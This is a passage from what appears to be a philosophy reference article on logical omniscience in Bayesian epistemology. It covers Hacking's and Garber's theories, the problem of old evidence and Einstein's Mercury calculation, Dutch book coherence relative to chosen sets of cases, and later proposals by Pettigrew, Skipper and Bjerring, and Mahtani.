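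Hacking's laws can allow a person's credences in three mutually exclusive outcomes to add up to 1.5. Suppose three horses race, there are no ties, and a gambler knows, of each pair of horses, that they cannot both win. She has credence 0.5 in each horse winning. Hacking's second law makes her credence in "the first or the second will win" equal to 1. Adding the 0.5 for the third horse would show that something has gone wrong, but the law allows this only if she knows that "the first or the second will win" excludes "the third will win". This follows immediately from what she knows, but she may not know it in the examiner's sense. In ordinary probability theory, one theorem covers any number of mutually exclusive sentences, but in Hacking's theory every use of that theorem depends on a further piece of knowledge.

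Garber also objects that the theory brings the disputed notion of knowledge into the foundations of probability. Suppose someone believed Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer of 1993 because of the first, faulty version of Wiles's proof. Her belief was true and she had good reasons for it, but most philosophers deny that a true belief resting on a faulty argument is knowledge. If they are right, it was still personally possible for her that the theorem was false, and a credence of 0.95 in it was coherent; otherwise, she had to be certain. Whether her credence was coherent therefore depends on what counts as knowledge, even though her own thinking is the same either way. This objection seems easier to answer than the one about structure, and a later version of the theory answers it by counting a case as possible until the person's own thinking has ruled it out.

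The most common objection is that Hacking excuses people who fail to make even one obvious inference. Skipper and Bjerring describe an employee who is wondering whether to ask for a pay rise. He knows that his boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work, and he can see that her bike is not there. Most people would put off the request. But suppose he never connects the two facts and has credence 0.9 that she is in a generous mood. He is still coherent by Hacking's standard, which does not require him to know what follows from what he knows.

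Philosophers who want weaker laws of probability have also made this point. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, calls it very unrealistic to expect scientists' credences to reflect every logical fact. But he complains, in a passage Skipper and Bjerring quote, that Hacking counts a person as rational "as long as the person is not aware of an incoherence." Skipper and Bjerring take Hacking's "better club" to be the bookmaker who knows no more than his customer. They reply that this bookmaker doesn't help, because he may have missed the same obvious step as the customer.

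That is a fair criticism of the equal-knowledge principle, but it leaves out Good's principle, which Hacking uses to explain why a person should think. Suppose that asking for the rise is worth 100 dollars to the employee if his boss is in a generous mood and costs him 200 dollars if she is not. With credence 0.9 that she is, he expects to gain 70 dollars by asking now. If he first worked out her mood, he would ask only if it was generous, and he would expect to gain 90 dollars. By his own credences, the inference is worth 20 dollars, and it takes him about a second, so he ought to have made it. Hacking can therefore criticise him for failing to think, but not for having incoherent credences.

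This kind of criticism depends on what is at stake. If the employee had no thought of asking for anything, he would have no reason to work out his boss's mood. Dogramaci reaches a similar result with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A hiker, Kelly, is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger herself. Dogramaci considers her irrational because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. He treats this as a requirement on her beliefs, whereas Good's principle gives her a reason to think about the danger only because she has something to decide.

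A more serious weakness of Good's principle is that it uses the person's own credences to measure the value of thinking. Suppose the employee is completely certain that his boss is in a generous mood. He expects to gain 100 dollars whether he asks now or thinks first, so by his own estimate the inference has no value. Hacking's laws allow him this certainty because he does not know that it is misplaced. The principle therefore gives people who are wrongly certain no reason to think, though they need one most.

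One could try to rule out such certainty with strict coherence, a stronger condition that forbids bets that might lose and cannot win. Someone with credence 1 in a sentence will pay 1 for a bet that pays 1 if it is true, so he breaks even at best. If the possible cases are personal ones, strict coherence allows certainty only about what a person knows. The employee would have to keep some doubt, but he could choose how much. At a credence of 0.9999, the inference would be worth 2 cents to him. A theory can fault the credence itself only if it requires people to follow some logic whether or not they have thought about it.

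## Can a coherent person be unsure what follows from what?

Garber's 1983 theory does require people to be certain of every tautology, whether or not they have thought about it, but it allows them to be unsure whether one sentence entails another. Garber developed the theory to solve a problem about scientific evidence.

Mercury orbits the sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the sun, slowly shifts around the sun. In the 19th century astronomers found that it shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravitation predicts. They put the unexplained part at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, according to *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017). In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, implies an extra shift of 43 seconds. He wrote that this discovery gave him heart palpitations, and it made him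 more confident that the theory was true.

### Old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), arguing that Bayesians cannot explain why Einstein's confidence rose. In their theory, evidence *e* confirms a hypothesis *h* for a person if her credence in *h* conditional on *e* is higher than her credence in *h*. The conditional credence is her credence in "*h* and *e*" divided by her credence in *e*. If she is already certain of *e*, her credence in *e* is 1 and her credence in "*h* and *e*" equals her credence in *h*, so the conditional credence also equals her credence in *h*. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit, so the orbit seems unable to confirm his theory for him.

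Garber replies that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that his theory entails the known motion of Mercury. If he had designed the theory to fit Mercury's orbit, he would have known this from the start and would have had no reason to become more confident. A logically omniscient person is always in that position, because she knows everything a hypothesis entails as soon as she considers it. Her first credence in it therefore already takes all the old evidence into account.

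The problem of old evidence suggests that assuming logical omniscience harms the Bayesian account of learning from observation, though Bayesians had generally accepted the assumption as a harmless idealization. Garber argues that if scientists have to discover what their theories entail, an account of how they learn from evidence must also explain how they learn logic.

He also objects that the standard theory treats logical ignorance as irrational and empirical ignorance as a mere lack of information. He wants a theory in which people learn logical and empirical facts in the same way.

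### Two models of learning logic

The usual Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. When a person learns *e*, her new credence in each sentence is her old credence in that sentence conditional on *e*. Garber considers extending this rule to logic, so that a person who learns that *h* entails *e* conditionalizes on "*h* entails *e*". But if this sentence is true, a coherent person seems to have credence 1 in it already, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing.

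The alternative is I. J. Good's idea of evolving probability, which he also called dynamic probability and applied to computer chess. Under this model, a person need not be coherent at any given time but should try to become so. When she learns that *h* entails *e*, she sets her credence in *e* conditional on *h* to 1, then adjusts her other credences to make them as coherent as she can. Garber could accept coherence as a mere goal, although this would mean that the theorems of probability apply to her only at the end of inquiry. He rejects the model for three other reasons.

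First, the model gives too little guidance. Suppose a person has credence 0.5 in *h* and 0.4 in "*h* and *e*", and then learns that *h* entails *e*. The two credences must now be equal. She could lower the first to 0.4, raise the second to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6. The model allows all three, so it doesn't determine whether the discovery should make her more or less confident in *h*.

Second, people would still learn logical facts by one rule and empirical facts by another. One could use evolving probability for both, but then learning from observation would be as indeterminate as learning logical facts.

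The third reason is the most serious. When *e* is old evidence, the person's credence in *e* conditional on *h* is already 1. The model therefore implies that she should not change her credences, and that Einstein's discovery should have had no effect on his.

### Entailment as an unanalysed sentence

To make conditionalization work, Garber has to show that a coherent person can have a credence between 0 and 1 in "*h* entails *e*". He does this by changing the language in which she has credences.

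Garber distinguishes two ideas of what Bayesians are trying to build. Global Bayesians want a scientific robot with credences in every sentence of an ideal language that can express all of science, mathematics and logic. For the robot, the possible cases are the logically possible ones, so it has to be logically omniscient. Garber doubts that such a language could exist. He also points out that statisticians assign probabilities only to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. He compares this local Bayesianism to using a hand-held calculator.

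A local language starts from a list of atomic sentences, which the calculator treats as having no internal structure. In a typical statistical problem, these are hypotheses and possible observations. "General relativity is true" may summarise pages of equations, but it enters the calculator as a single letter. The user still relies on what the letters mean when she chooses her first credences and when she decides whether an observation has occurred.

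Garber treats "*h* entails *e*" as one more atomic sentence. The possible cases are now all the ways of making the atomic sentences true or false. With just *h*, *e* and "*h* entails *e*", there are eight cases, and "*h* entails *e*" is false in four of them.

Suppose a person has credence 0.4 in "*h* entails *e*" and sells a bet on it for 0.40. If *h* entails *e*, she must pay 1, and a bookmaker who has worked through the derivation knows this. But in the four of her eight cases where "*h* entails *e*" is false, she keeps the 0.40 and pays nothing, so the bet is not a Dutch book in her local language. Coherence in that language requires certainty only about sentences that are true in all eight cases, such as "either *h* entails *e* or it does not".

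### Building in modus ponens

So far, nothing in the calculator connects "*h* entails *e*" with *h* and *e*. A person could be certain that *h* is true and that *h* entails *e*, and still think *e* is false. Garber rules this out with a condition he calls (K*). In his notation, where *A* ⊢ *B* stands for "*A* entails *B*", it is

P(*A* & *B* & *A* ⊢ *B*) = P(*A* & *A* ⊢ *B*).

A person must give no credence to any case in which *A* is true, *A* entails *B*, and *B* is false. This requirement builds in modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer *B* from *A* and "*A* entails *B*".

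He states the result for a language with infinitely many ordinary atomic sentences, all their combinations using "and", "or", "not" and "if", and a new atomic sentence "*A* entails *B*" for every pair of those combinations. Entailments cannot be nested, so the language has no sentence meaning "*A* entails that *B* entails *C*". Three theorems show how (K*) works in this language.

T1 lists what follows from (K*). If a person is certain that *A* entails *B*, she must be certain that *A* is not true while *B* is false. If she learns that *A* entails *B* and that *B* is false, she must conclude that *A* is false. She must also reject any hypothesis she knows entails two sentences that contradict each other in the original language. Each result comes from giving zero credence to the cases that (K*) forbids.

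By T2, (K*) does not bring logical omniscience back. Some coherent credences satisfy (K*) and lie strictly between 0 and 1 for almost every entailment sentence. The only exceptions are sentences stating that a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0. In the main case, the proof treats "*A* entails *B*" as interchangeable with "not *A*", so the two get the same credence. "*A*, and *A* entails *B*" is then treated as "*A* and not *A*" and gets credence 0, so both sides of (K*) are 0 and the condition holds.

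This shows that such credences exist, but they don't fit Einstein's case. Anyone who had them would reject a hypothesis as soon as she learned that it entailed anything. She could also be certain only of tautologies, so Mercury's orbit could not be old evidence for her.

T3 fills the gap by showing that, under some conditions that exclude trivial cases, one can choose any credences between 0 and 1 for *h* and for "*h* entails *e*". Infinitely many sets of coherent credences then have these values, satisfy (K*), give *e* credence 1, and give *h* a higher credence conditional on "*h* entails *e*" than unconditionally.

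### From 0.4 to 0.75

Garber's example shows how the proof works. A person is certain of *e*, has credence 0.4 in *h*, and has credence 0.4 that *h* entails *e*. Because she is certain of *e*, she gives weight to only four of her eight cases.

| | *h* entails *e* | *h* does not entail *e* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

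If she considered the two questions unrelated, the top left entry would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Garber adds 0.14 to it and to the bottom right entry, and subtracts 0.14 from the other two. The totals stay the same, but *h* and "*h* entails *e*" now tend to be true together.

When she finds a proof that *h* entails *e*, she conditionalizes on that sentence, which leaves only the first column. Her new credence in *h* is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. If she had found instead that *h* does not entail *e*, her credence would have fallen to 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 0.17. She is coherent before and after the discovery, and she learns the logical fact by the same rule she uses for observations.

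### What she must still know

A person who satisfies Garber's conditions must be certain of every truth-functional tautology of the enlarged language, including those built from entailment sentences. Some of these tautologies are too long for anyone to check.

The demand has an odd consequence when *A* entails *B* by a truth table. "If *A* then *B*" is then a tautology, so she must be certain of it, but "*A* entails *B*" is atomic, so she may doubt it. Garber replies that the first sentence means only that "if *A* then *B*" is true, while the second means that it is valid, or true in every case, and one can know that it is true without knowing that it is valid. For anyone who still finds this strange, he offers an extra rule that requires certainty about truth-table entailments. He thinks the rule would do little harm because scientists usually want to know what follows in a logic richer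 than truth-functional logic.

Eells objects that the theory demands both too much and too little. It requires certainty about tautologies of any length, but allows a person to doubt that "everything that is *F* is *F*". That sentence counts as atomic because its structure depends on the word "everything". Even with a stronger logic for the local language, the theory would still require certainty about some very complicated truths and allow doubt about some very simple ones.

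Howson also points out that a theory and its evidence may have a truth-functional structure that the person's calculation leaves out. If two sentences *A* and *B* of the local language display the same structure, the person must see the connection between them but may miss the identical connection between the theory and the evidence. He calls this "selective blindness".

The complaint about demanding too much is less serious for the small problems the calculator is meant for, since someone who enters three sentences has only eight cases to check. The complaint about demanding too little is harder to answer, because the user decides what to leave unanalysed. Eells would prefer to draw the line by complexity, so that a rational person must see simple logical facts of every kind but may miss complicated ones. He suggests that rationality might come in degrees that reflect where a person's line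 falls, but he does not propose a measure of complexity.

### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

(K*) is the only formal link between Garber's new sentences and entailment, but Garber notes that it also holds if "*A* entails *B*" simply means "*A* and *B*". Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, considers this a serious failure. He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that Einstein must have conditionalized on something, admits not knowing what, and calls it "*h* entails *e*". Garber's solution is supposed to improve on this by identifying what Einstein learned. Van Fraassen argues that it can do so only if the new sentence behaves like a statement of entailment, which takes more than modus ponens.

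In the case of old evidence, (K*) contributes even less than he suggests. It rules out cases in which *h* is true, *h* entails *e*, and *e* is false, but a person who is certain of *e* already gives those cases no credence. Every number in the table above would still be allowed if "*h* entails *e*" were replaced with "this coin will land heads".

Garber mentions other relations that the symbol could stand for, such as *e* being a positive instance of *h*. Van Fraassen replies that these don't satisfy (K*). For example, a reading of pressure 2, volume 4 and temperature 8/*r* is a positive instance of the gas law *PV* = *rT*, but the law could be true without any gas ever being in that state. Eells doesn't think a solution has to choose one relation in advance, because he expects scientists to discover different relations between theory and evidence in different investigations.

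The natural way to strengthen (K*) is to add conditional proof, the rule that if one can derive *B* by assuming *A*, one may conclude that *A* entails *B*. In van Fraassen's version for credences, a person must be certain that *A* entails *B* if "*A* and not *B*" has credence 0 in every set of credences she could reach from her present ones by learning.

This brings the original problem back. Someone who is certain of *e* has credence 0 in "*h* and not *e*", and conditionalization can never raise a credence from 0. She must therefore be certain that *h* entails *e*, whatever *h* is, and so has nothing to discover. Van Fraassen proves more generally that under both rules "*A* entails *B*" always has the same credence as "it is not the case that *A* is true and *B* is false". (K*) prevents the credence in the entailment from being higher. It cannot be lower either. Suppose the person learns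 only that it is not the case that *A* is true and *B* is false. The new rule then requires her to be certain that *A* entails *B*. Since she learned by conditionalizing, her earlier credence in the entailment, conditional on what she learned, must already have been 1.

A defender of Garber can reject the new rule because it treats whatever a person has ruled out by observation as if logic ruled it out. Someone who has seen that it is raining would have to be certain that every hypothesis entails rain. Van Fraassen sees that one could avoid this by using the credences the person would have had without the evidence, but he doubts that anyone can say what those are. If astronomers had never noticed Mercury's motion, science would have had to develop very differently, and it is hard to know what they would have made of Einstein's theory.

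Garber can also reply that the calculator contains no more of the meaning of *h* than of "*h* entails *e*". The second sentence is about entailment because the person accepts it when she sees a proof. This seems a fair answer, but coherence then puts few limits on how beliefs about logic should fit together. He concedes, for example, that (K*) does not make entailment transitive, so a person may be certain that *h* entails *e* and that *e* entails *f*, but also that *h* does not entail *f*. One could add a rule against this, and other rules like it, but he notes that each one brings the theory closer to logical omniscience.

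### Must the discovery raise her credence?

T3 shows that learning of an entailment can raise a person's credence in a hypothesis, but not that it should. If we swap Garber's additions and subtractions of 0.14, the first column of the table becomes 0.02 and 0.38. The person is still coherent and still satisfies (K*), but learning that *h* entails *e* now lowers her credence in *h* from 0.4 to 0.05.

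Garber answers that, in general, the discovery raises her credence in *h* exactly when she considers the entailment more likely if *h* is true than if *h* is false. He could not find an informative description of when this is reasonable. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives an example where it is not. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value for the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, one would suspect that the theory was inconsistent and therefore implied everything.

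Jeffrey looked for conditions under which credence has to rise. He suggests that Newton, before he knew the details, expected his theory of gravitation to imply the truth about the tides. In Eells's simplified version, a person is certain of *e* but unsure whether *h* entails *e*, "not *e*", or neither, and she is sure that it does not entail both. The important condition is that she would not lose confidence in *h* on learning that it entails one or the other.

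Suppose her credence in *h* is 0.4, her credence that *h* entails *e* is 0.3, and her credence that *h* entails "not *e*" is 0.1. If she learned only that *h* entails one of the two, her credence in *h* would stay at 0.4 or rise. She would then be 75% confident that *h* entails *e*, which is true, and 25% confident that it entails "not *e*", which is false. In the second case, her credence in *h* would be 0 by (K*). Her credence in *h* given that it entails *e*, multiplied by 0.75, must therefore be at least 0.4, so that credence is at least 0.53.

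The condition is not always reasonable. Suppose the person has no idea which way the entailment goes and gives each direction the same credence. The same calculation then requires her credence in *h* to at least double when she learns that *h* entails *e*. She cannot satisfy the condition if her credence starts at 0.6, because it would have to rise above 1. Eells raises this problem, as does the philosopher John Earman in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that a definite prediction is a reason to investigate a theory but hardly a reason to believe it, because a theory with more content can be wrong in more ways.

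Earman considered two other conditions. One requires the person to be more confident in *h* if it entails *e* than if it entails neither *e* nor not-*e*. Sprenger objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other requires her to be certain from the start that *h* entails either *e* or not-*e*. Earman thought this too strong, since even Einstein's published explanation did not prove that his equations had only one solution that fitted the problem.

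In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) replace entailment with the claim that *h* is a satisfactory explanation of *e*. They also consider whether *h*'s nearest competitor explains *e*, and they do not assume that the person is certain of *e*. They show that learning that *h* satisfactorily explains *e* raises her credence in *h* if her credences meet four further conditions.

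Sprenger uses the credences that a scientist would have if she understood the theories but did not know the full record of observations. One of his conditions is that if *h* is false, whether *h* entails *e* makes no difference to the credence in *e*. He illustrates this with Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip and mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket if he had gone. His remark shouldn't change anyone's credence that he will buy a jacket.

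For example, suppose such a scientist has credence 0.4 in *h* and credence 0.4 that *h* entails *e*, and thinks that whether the entailment holds has no bearing on whether *h* is true. She expects *e* with credence 1 if *h* is true and entails it, 0.5 if *h* is true but does not entail it, and 0.2 if *h* is false. These numbers satisfy Sprenger's conditions. Her credence in *h* given *e* alone is 0.70, and it rises to about 0.77 if she also learns that *h* entails *e*, because she then expects *e* more strongly if *h* is true.

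This explains why the discovery should matter, but Sprenger's result applies to Einstein only if his actual confidence should change as the hypothetical scientist's does. Garber had set aside hypothetical credences for cases like Einstein's because Einstein's confidence actually rose.

Both proposals are also meant to cover theories that explain the evidence without entailing it, for instance by making it probable. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's own solution for the sake of argument but argues that the extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, consider none of the existing solutions definitive. They suggest that a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way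 to account for the known evidence.

Eells doubts that any general condition determines when a discovered entailment should raise someone's credence. It depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else she believes. The same is true of ordinary evidence, where coherence doesn't determine which observations should raise which credences either. This seems enough for the question of logical omniscience, because Garber needed to show that a coherent person can learn from a proof, and a theory of coherence need not determine how much she should learn from it.

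### Howson's objections

Howson thinks the whole approach is mistaken, partly because entailment is a mathematical matter. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns "*h* entails *e*" into a statement of arithmetic. Garber's theory therefore allows a fact of arithmetic to confirm a theory of physics, which Howson finds bizarre. But scientists often change their minds because of calculations, and Einstein's own discovery was the result of one. It would be bizarre for arithmetic to support general relativity without any evidence about Mercury, but in Garber's example the person already has that evidence.

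Howson's main objection is that Garber misidentifies what confirmed general relativity. Physicists, Einstein included, have always said that Mercury's orbit confirms the theory. According to Garber, Einstein's discovery that the theory entails the orbit confirmed it for him. Howson accepts that the discovery raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could also do that without being evidence for anything.

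Howson prefers an older theory, objective Bayesianism, in which a probability measures how strongly some stated information supports a sentence, whatever anyone believes. The date when astronomers discovered Mercury's motion then makes no difference, because one can leave its orbit out of the stated information and ask how probable each theory makes it. General relativity makes the observed motion practically certain, while Newton's theory makes it extremely improbable. If general relativity made the motion a thousand times more probable than Newton's theory does, for example, this evidence would turn odds of 1 to 10 on general relativity into odds of 100 to 1.

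This is a good account of why Mercury's orbit is evidence for general relativity. It is less informative about Einstein's position before he did the calculation, when he did not yet know what probability general relativity gave to the observed motion. Howson describes what an ideal reasoner should conclude when told of the entailment, but his theory does not assign the entailment itself a credence between 0 and 1.

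He does not see this as a defect. Church proved that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. Nobody has weakened deductive logic as a result, and he sees no more reason to weaken the laws of probability. People can learn to recognise some logical truths, usually from proofs, and being rational involves accepting such proofs when one sees them. However, a person may have to bet or plan before anyone has found a proof, and she then needs a credence, which deductive logic does not require of her.

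Howson concedes that Garber drew attention to a problem every kind of Bayesian must eventually face, because mathematicians talk about how probable a conjecture is. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which had a great many confirming instances but no proof when he wrote. In Garber's theory, a person who is certain of the axioms of mathematics can be 95% confident of a conjecture and still be coherent, even if the axioms entail it without her knowing it.

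## What does a Dutch book show when the bookmaker's logic is limited too?

A bookmaker can be sure of a profit only if he can rule out every case in which he would lose. Hacking's and Garber's theories protect people who are ignorant of logic from a sure loss by leaving some of those cases open. One theorem covers both theories and the classical one.

### Coherence relative to a set of cases

For a finite list of sentences, a valuation assigns 1 or 0 to each sentence, and it is admissible if it counts as a possible case. De Finetti's test admits the valuations that logic allows, but one can use any set of valuations, including logically impossible ones. The theorem is that there is a book on which the agent loses under every admissible valuation exactly when her credences are not a weighted average of those valuations. If no such book exists, her credences are coherent relative to that set.

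In one half of the proof, her credences are a weighted average of the rows. The price of each bet is then the weighted average of what it pays, so her gain from any set of bets averages zero under those weights, and she cannot lose on every row.

The other half is geometric. Her credences in two sentences are a point in a square, and the weighted averages of the rows fill a shape with those rows as its corners. (The same argument works for more sentences, in more dimensions.) Suppose her point *c* lies outside the shape, and let *m* be the point of the shape nearest to *c*. A line through *m* at right angles to the path from *m* to *c* has the whole shape on it or on the side away from *c*, because otherwise some other point of the shape would be nearer to *c*.

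The bookmaker takes his stakes from the difference *s* = *c* − *m*. Where an entry of *s* is positive, he sells her that many bets on the sentence, and where it is negative, he buys that many from her. Her gain on a row *v* is

*s* · (*v* − *c*) = *s* · (*v* − *m*) − *s* · *s*,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The first term on the right is never positive, because *v* is not on her side of the line. She therefore loses at least *s* · *s*, the squared distance from *c* to *m*.

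For the weekend forecast, *c* is (0.6, 0.4) and the nearest point *m* is (0.5, 0.5), so *s* is (0.1, −0.1). The agent buys a tenth of a bet on rain on both days and sells a tenth of a bet on rain on Saturday. This is the earlier book at a tenth of the size, and she loses at least 0.02.

The proof doesn't require the rows to obey logic, and they need not even consist of 1s and 0s. *Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) includes a version, proved by Kühr and Mundici in 2007, that also covers truth values between 0 and 1.

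Admitting more rows of truth values can only weaken the coherence requirement, because a Dutch book must then make the bettor lose in more cases. Savage's example of a remote digit of π shows how large the effect can be. The list in this example has ten sentences, one for each possible digit.

| Admissible valuations | Number of rows | Coherent credences |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one that is mathematically correct | 1 | 1 for the correct digit, 0 for the others |
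| Every row with exactly one true sentence | 10 | Any that add up to 1 |
| Every combination of true and false | 1,024 | Any at all |

Classical coherence uses the single row. Hacking's theory uses ten rows for someone who knows only that exactly one digit is correct. Garber's theory starts with every combination of truth values for his atomic sentences and removes those that violate modus ponens, so *h*, *e* and "*h* entails *e*" have seven admissible rows instead of eight.

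The theorem holds for all these sets, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Before criticising someone with a Dutch book, one must argue that the cases it covers are the ones that matter for her.

### Cases a person has not ruled out

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues for a version of Hacking's choice. Counting only the actual world would make a person irrational whenever she picked an option that turned out worse than another, and so would confuse the rational choice with the best one. Pettigrew takes rationality to mean doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective, so the cases that matter are those a person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. For example, she may never have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are finitely many primes. Hacking defines these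 cases in terms of knowledge, which was one of Garber's complaints, but Pettigrew does not.

Some philosophers instead defend the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them could have had other credences that were closer to the truth in every possible case. Pettigrew points out that this argument, like the Dutch book argument, requires choosing which cases count as possible, and that the same credences pass both tests.

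Dogramaci worries that such a requirement is empty because, for any sentence, there might be somebody who has not ruled it out. Pettigrew replies that it still constrains each individual. For example, Pettigrew has proved (*p* → *q*) → (¬*q* → ¬*p*) many times, so he would be incoherent if he lapsed and had credence 0.5 in it.

The theory also restores some of the structure that Garber found lacking in Hacking's. The gambler described earlier has credence 0.5 in each of three horses winning and knows, of each pair, that they cannot both win. If this knowledge rules out every row with two or more winners, each remaining row contains at most one 1, so her credences must add up to no more than 1. They add up to 1.5, which violates this requirement whether or not she has noticed.

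This raises the worry that logical omniscience has returned on a smaller scale. A person might not realise that a sentence is true in every case she has left open. Pettigrew answers that this cannot happen, because the person's own thinking has ruled out the other cases. But a Sudoku puzzle seems to be a counterexample. The rules and the printed digits are easy to understand, and together they leave only one way to fill the grid. If learning a fact rules out every case in which it is false, the solver has ruled out every wrong grid before she writes anything, and she must be certain of every square. Pettigrew could say that the solver rules out a grid only when she considers it. But then the gambler may not have ruled out the case in which all three horses win, because she may never have considered it. If she gives half the weight to that case and half to the case in which none of them wins,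 her credences of 0.5 are coherent again.

Pettigrew also extends Hacking's theory to learning. When a person learns a sentence in which she already has a credence, she conditionalizes as usual. Other discoveries only remove cases she had considered possible. For example, if she has credence 1/4 in *A*, 2/3 in *B* and 3/4 in "*A* or *B*", and a truth table shows her that *A* and *B* cannot both be true, she removes the cases in which both are true.

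| Case | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only *A* true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only *B* true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

She removes the first row and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Her credences become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew calls this kind of rule superconditioning. He proves that a person whose plan for learning does not fit it is vulnerable to a set of bets, some made before she learns and some after, that together lose money in every case she has left open.

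In this example the three credences fix the weights, but often they do not. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in each of *A*, *B* and *C*, and then discovers that *C* is another way of writing "*A* or *B*". If all her weight was on cases where all three are true or all three are false, nothing changes. But with the same credences, she could have weighted the cases so that the only one with any weight left after the discovery makes *A* true and *B* false. Her credence in *A* then jumps to 1. Superconditioning allows both plans. Garber had rejected Good's evolving probability partly because it gave too little guidance, and the same complaint applies here.

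Pettigrew keeps Garber's entailment sentences too, because Einstein already gave no weight to the case that his discovery about Mercury would have removed.

Pettigrew follows Hacking in judging when ignorance of logic is irrational by Good's principle that a person should think when she expects the benefit to outweigh the effort. If her credences fit several sets of weights, she is obliged to think only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort under all of them. A logic teacher who doubts a simple law is therefore more open to criticism than a first-year student, for whom the derivation takes much more effort. Pettigrew also proves a version of the principle in which the benefit is more accurate credences. This gives even a person with nothing to decide some reason to think, though how much depends on how she weighs accuracy against effort. A being that could reason without effort would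 be rationally required to be logically omniscient. It could still be ignorant of empirical facts, because gathering evidence would still take effort.

### Cases that respect only the easy steps

Ideally, a set of cases between Hacking's and the classical one would exclude obvious blunders but allow subtle ones. The natural proposal, to admit a row only if it respects every easy step of reasoning, reduces to classical coherence because chains of easy steps reach every logical consequence. As Skipper and Bjerring point out, if *A* entails *B*, a row that makes *A* true and *B* false must break some easy step in the proof of *B* from *A*. The proposal therefore excludes every such row.

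They respond by putting no restrictions on the cases and describing how a person's credences can change when she reasons. In their theory, a world can be any set of sentences, even a contradictory one. A person's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that contain it. If she can perform *n* steps of inference, she can add to each world sentences that follow from it within *n* steps, without changing the world's weight. They prove that if *B* follows from *A* in at most *n* steps, she can reach a credence in *B* at least as high as her credence in *A*.

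Suppose an employee is certain that his boss is generous only if she cycled, and certain that she didn't cycle, but has credence 0.9 that she is generous. He can infer "she is not generous" from the two certain premises in one step. All his worlds contain both premises, so he can add the conclusion to all of them and become certain of it. But the step doesn't remove any sentences or worlds, so nine tenths of his weight is still on worlds that contain "she is generous", and his credence in that remains 0.9. Skipper and Bjerring's theory represents his ability to draw the conclusion, but it needs a further rule to make him give up the belief that conflicts with it.

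They also accept that the theory describes which inferences a person can make, not which ones she should. They doubt that a formal theory should demand any particular inference, since a person who made every inference within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities. Pettigrew considers their project complementary to his, because theirs describes how a person reaches a logical conclusion and his describes what she should do with it.

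Another way to avoid the collapse is to leave out some lines of the proof. Gaifman did this for arithmetic in 2004. As Pettigrew describes it, all of a person's logical reasoning at a given time must take place within an impoverished language. If the language lacks the intermediate steps, a row can be consistent with every easy step it contains and still make the premises true and the conclusion false.

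Suppose, for example, that a person's list includes "17 × 24 = 408" but nothing about 17 × 20 or 17 × 4. No easy step leads from the other sentences on her list to the product, so she may have credence 0.6 in it. If she adds "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" and is certain of both, she must also be certain of the product, because it now follows by an easy step. What coherence requires of her therefore depends on which sentences she considers, and she can avoid a demanding conclusion by not considering the steps that lead to it.

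### A bookmaker who does not know what the words mean

Another proposal limits the bookmaker's knowledge of language but not his logic. Suppose Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only 0.8 in the sentence "my credence that London is a capital is 0.75". A bookmaker who can see her credences can pay her 0.80 for a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true, and he is sure to collect. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) argues that Charlotte is not incoherent, since a coherent person may be unsure of facts about herself.

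In Mahtani's test, a book shows incoherence only if the agent loses money under every interpretation of the sentences. The bookmaker understands words like "all" and "not", but not "London" or "credence". If "credence" is interpreted as half of Charlotte's actual credence, the sentence is false and she keeps the 0.80, so the bet is not a Dutch book.

The Dutch books for the laws of probability still work, because they depend only on logical form. Someone with credence 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation pays 1.10 for two bets and gets back exactly 1, whatever "whale" and "mammal" mean. Coherence therefore still requires full logical omniscience. Savage's agent can be unsure of a digit of π without facing a sure loss, because the symbols in a statement about π can be given other meanings. But if she is certain of Robinson arithmetic, which is enough to compute the digit,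 the correct answer is true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true. A bookmaker can then sell her a bet on the axioms for 1, buy a bet on the correct digit from her for 0.10, and be sure of gaining at least 0.90.

Mahtani notes that "There are at least two things" is an awkward case because it is true and contains only logical words, so it has the same meaning under every interpretation. A person with credence 0.6 in it would sell a bet that pays 1 if it is true for 0.60 and be certain to lose 0.40, although doubting it seems deluded rather than incoherent. Mahtani suggests also limiting what the bookmaker knows about the world.

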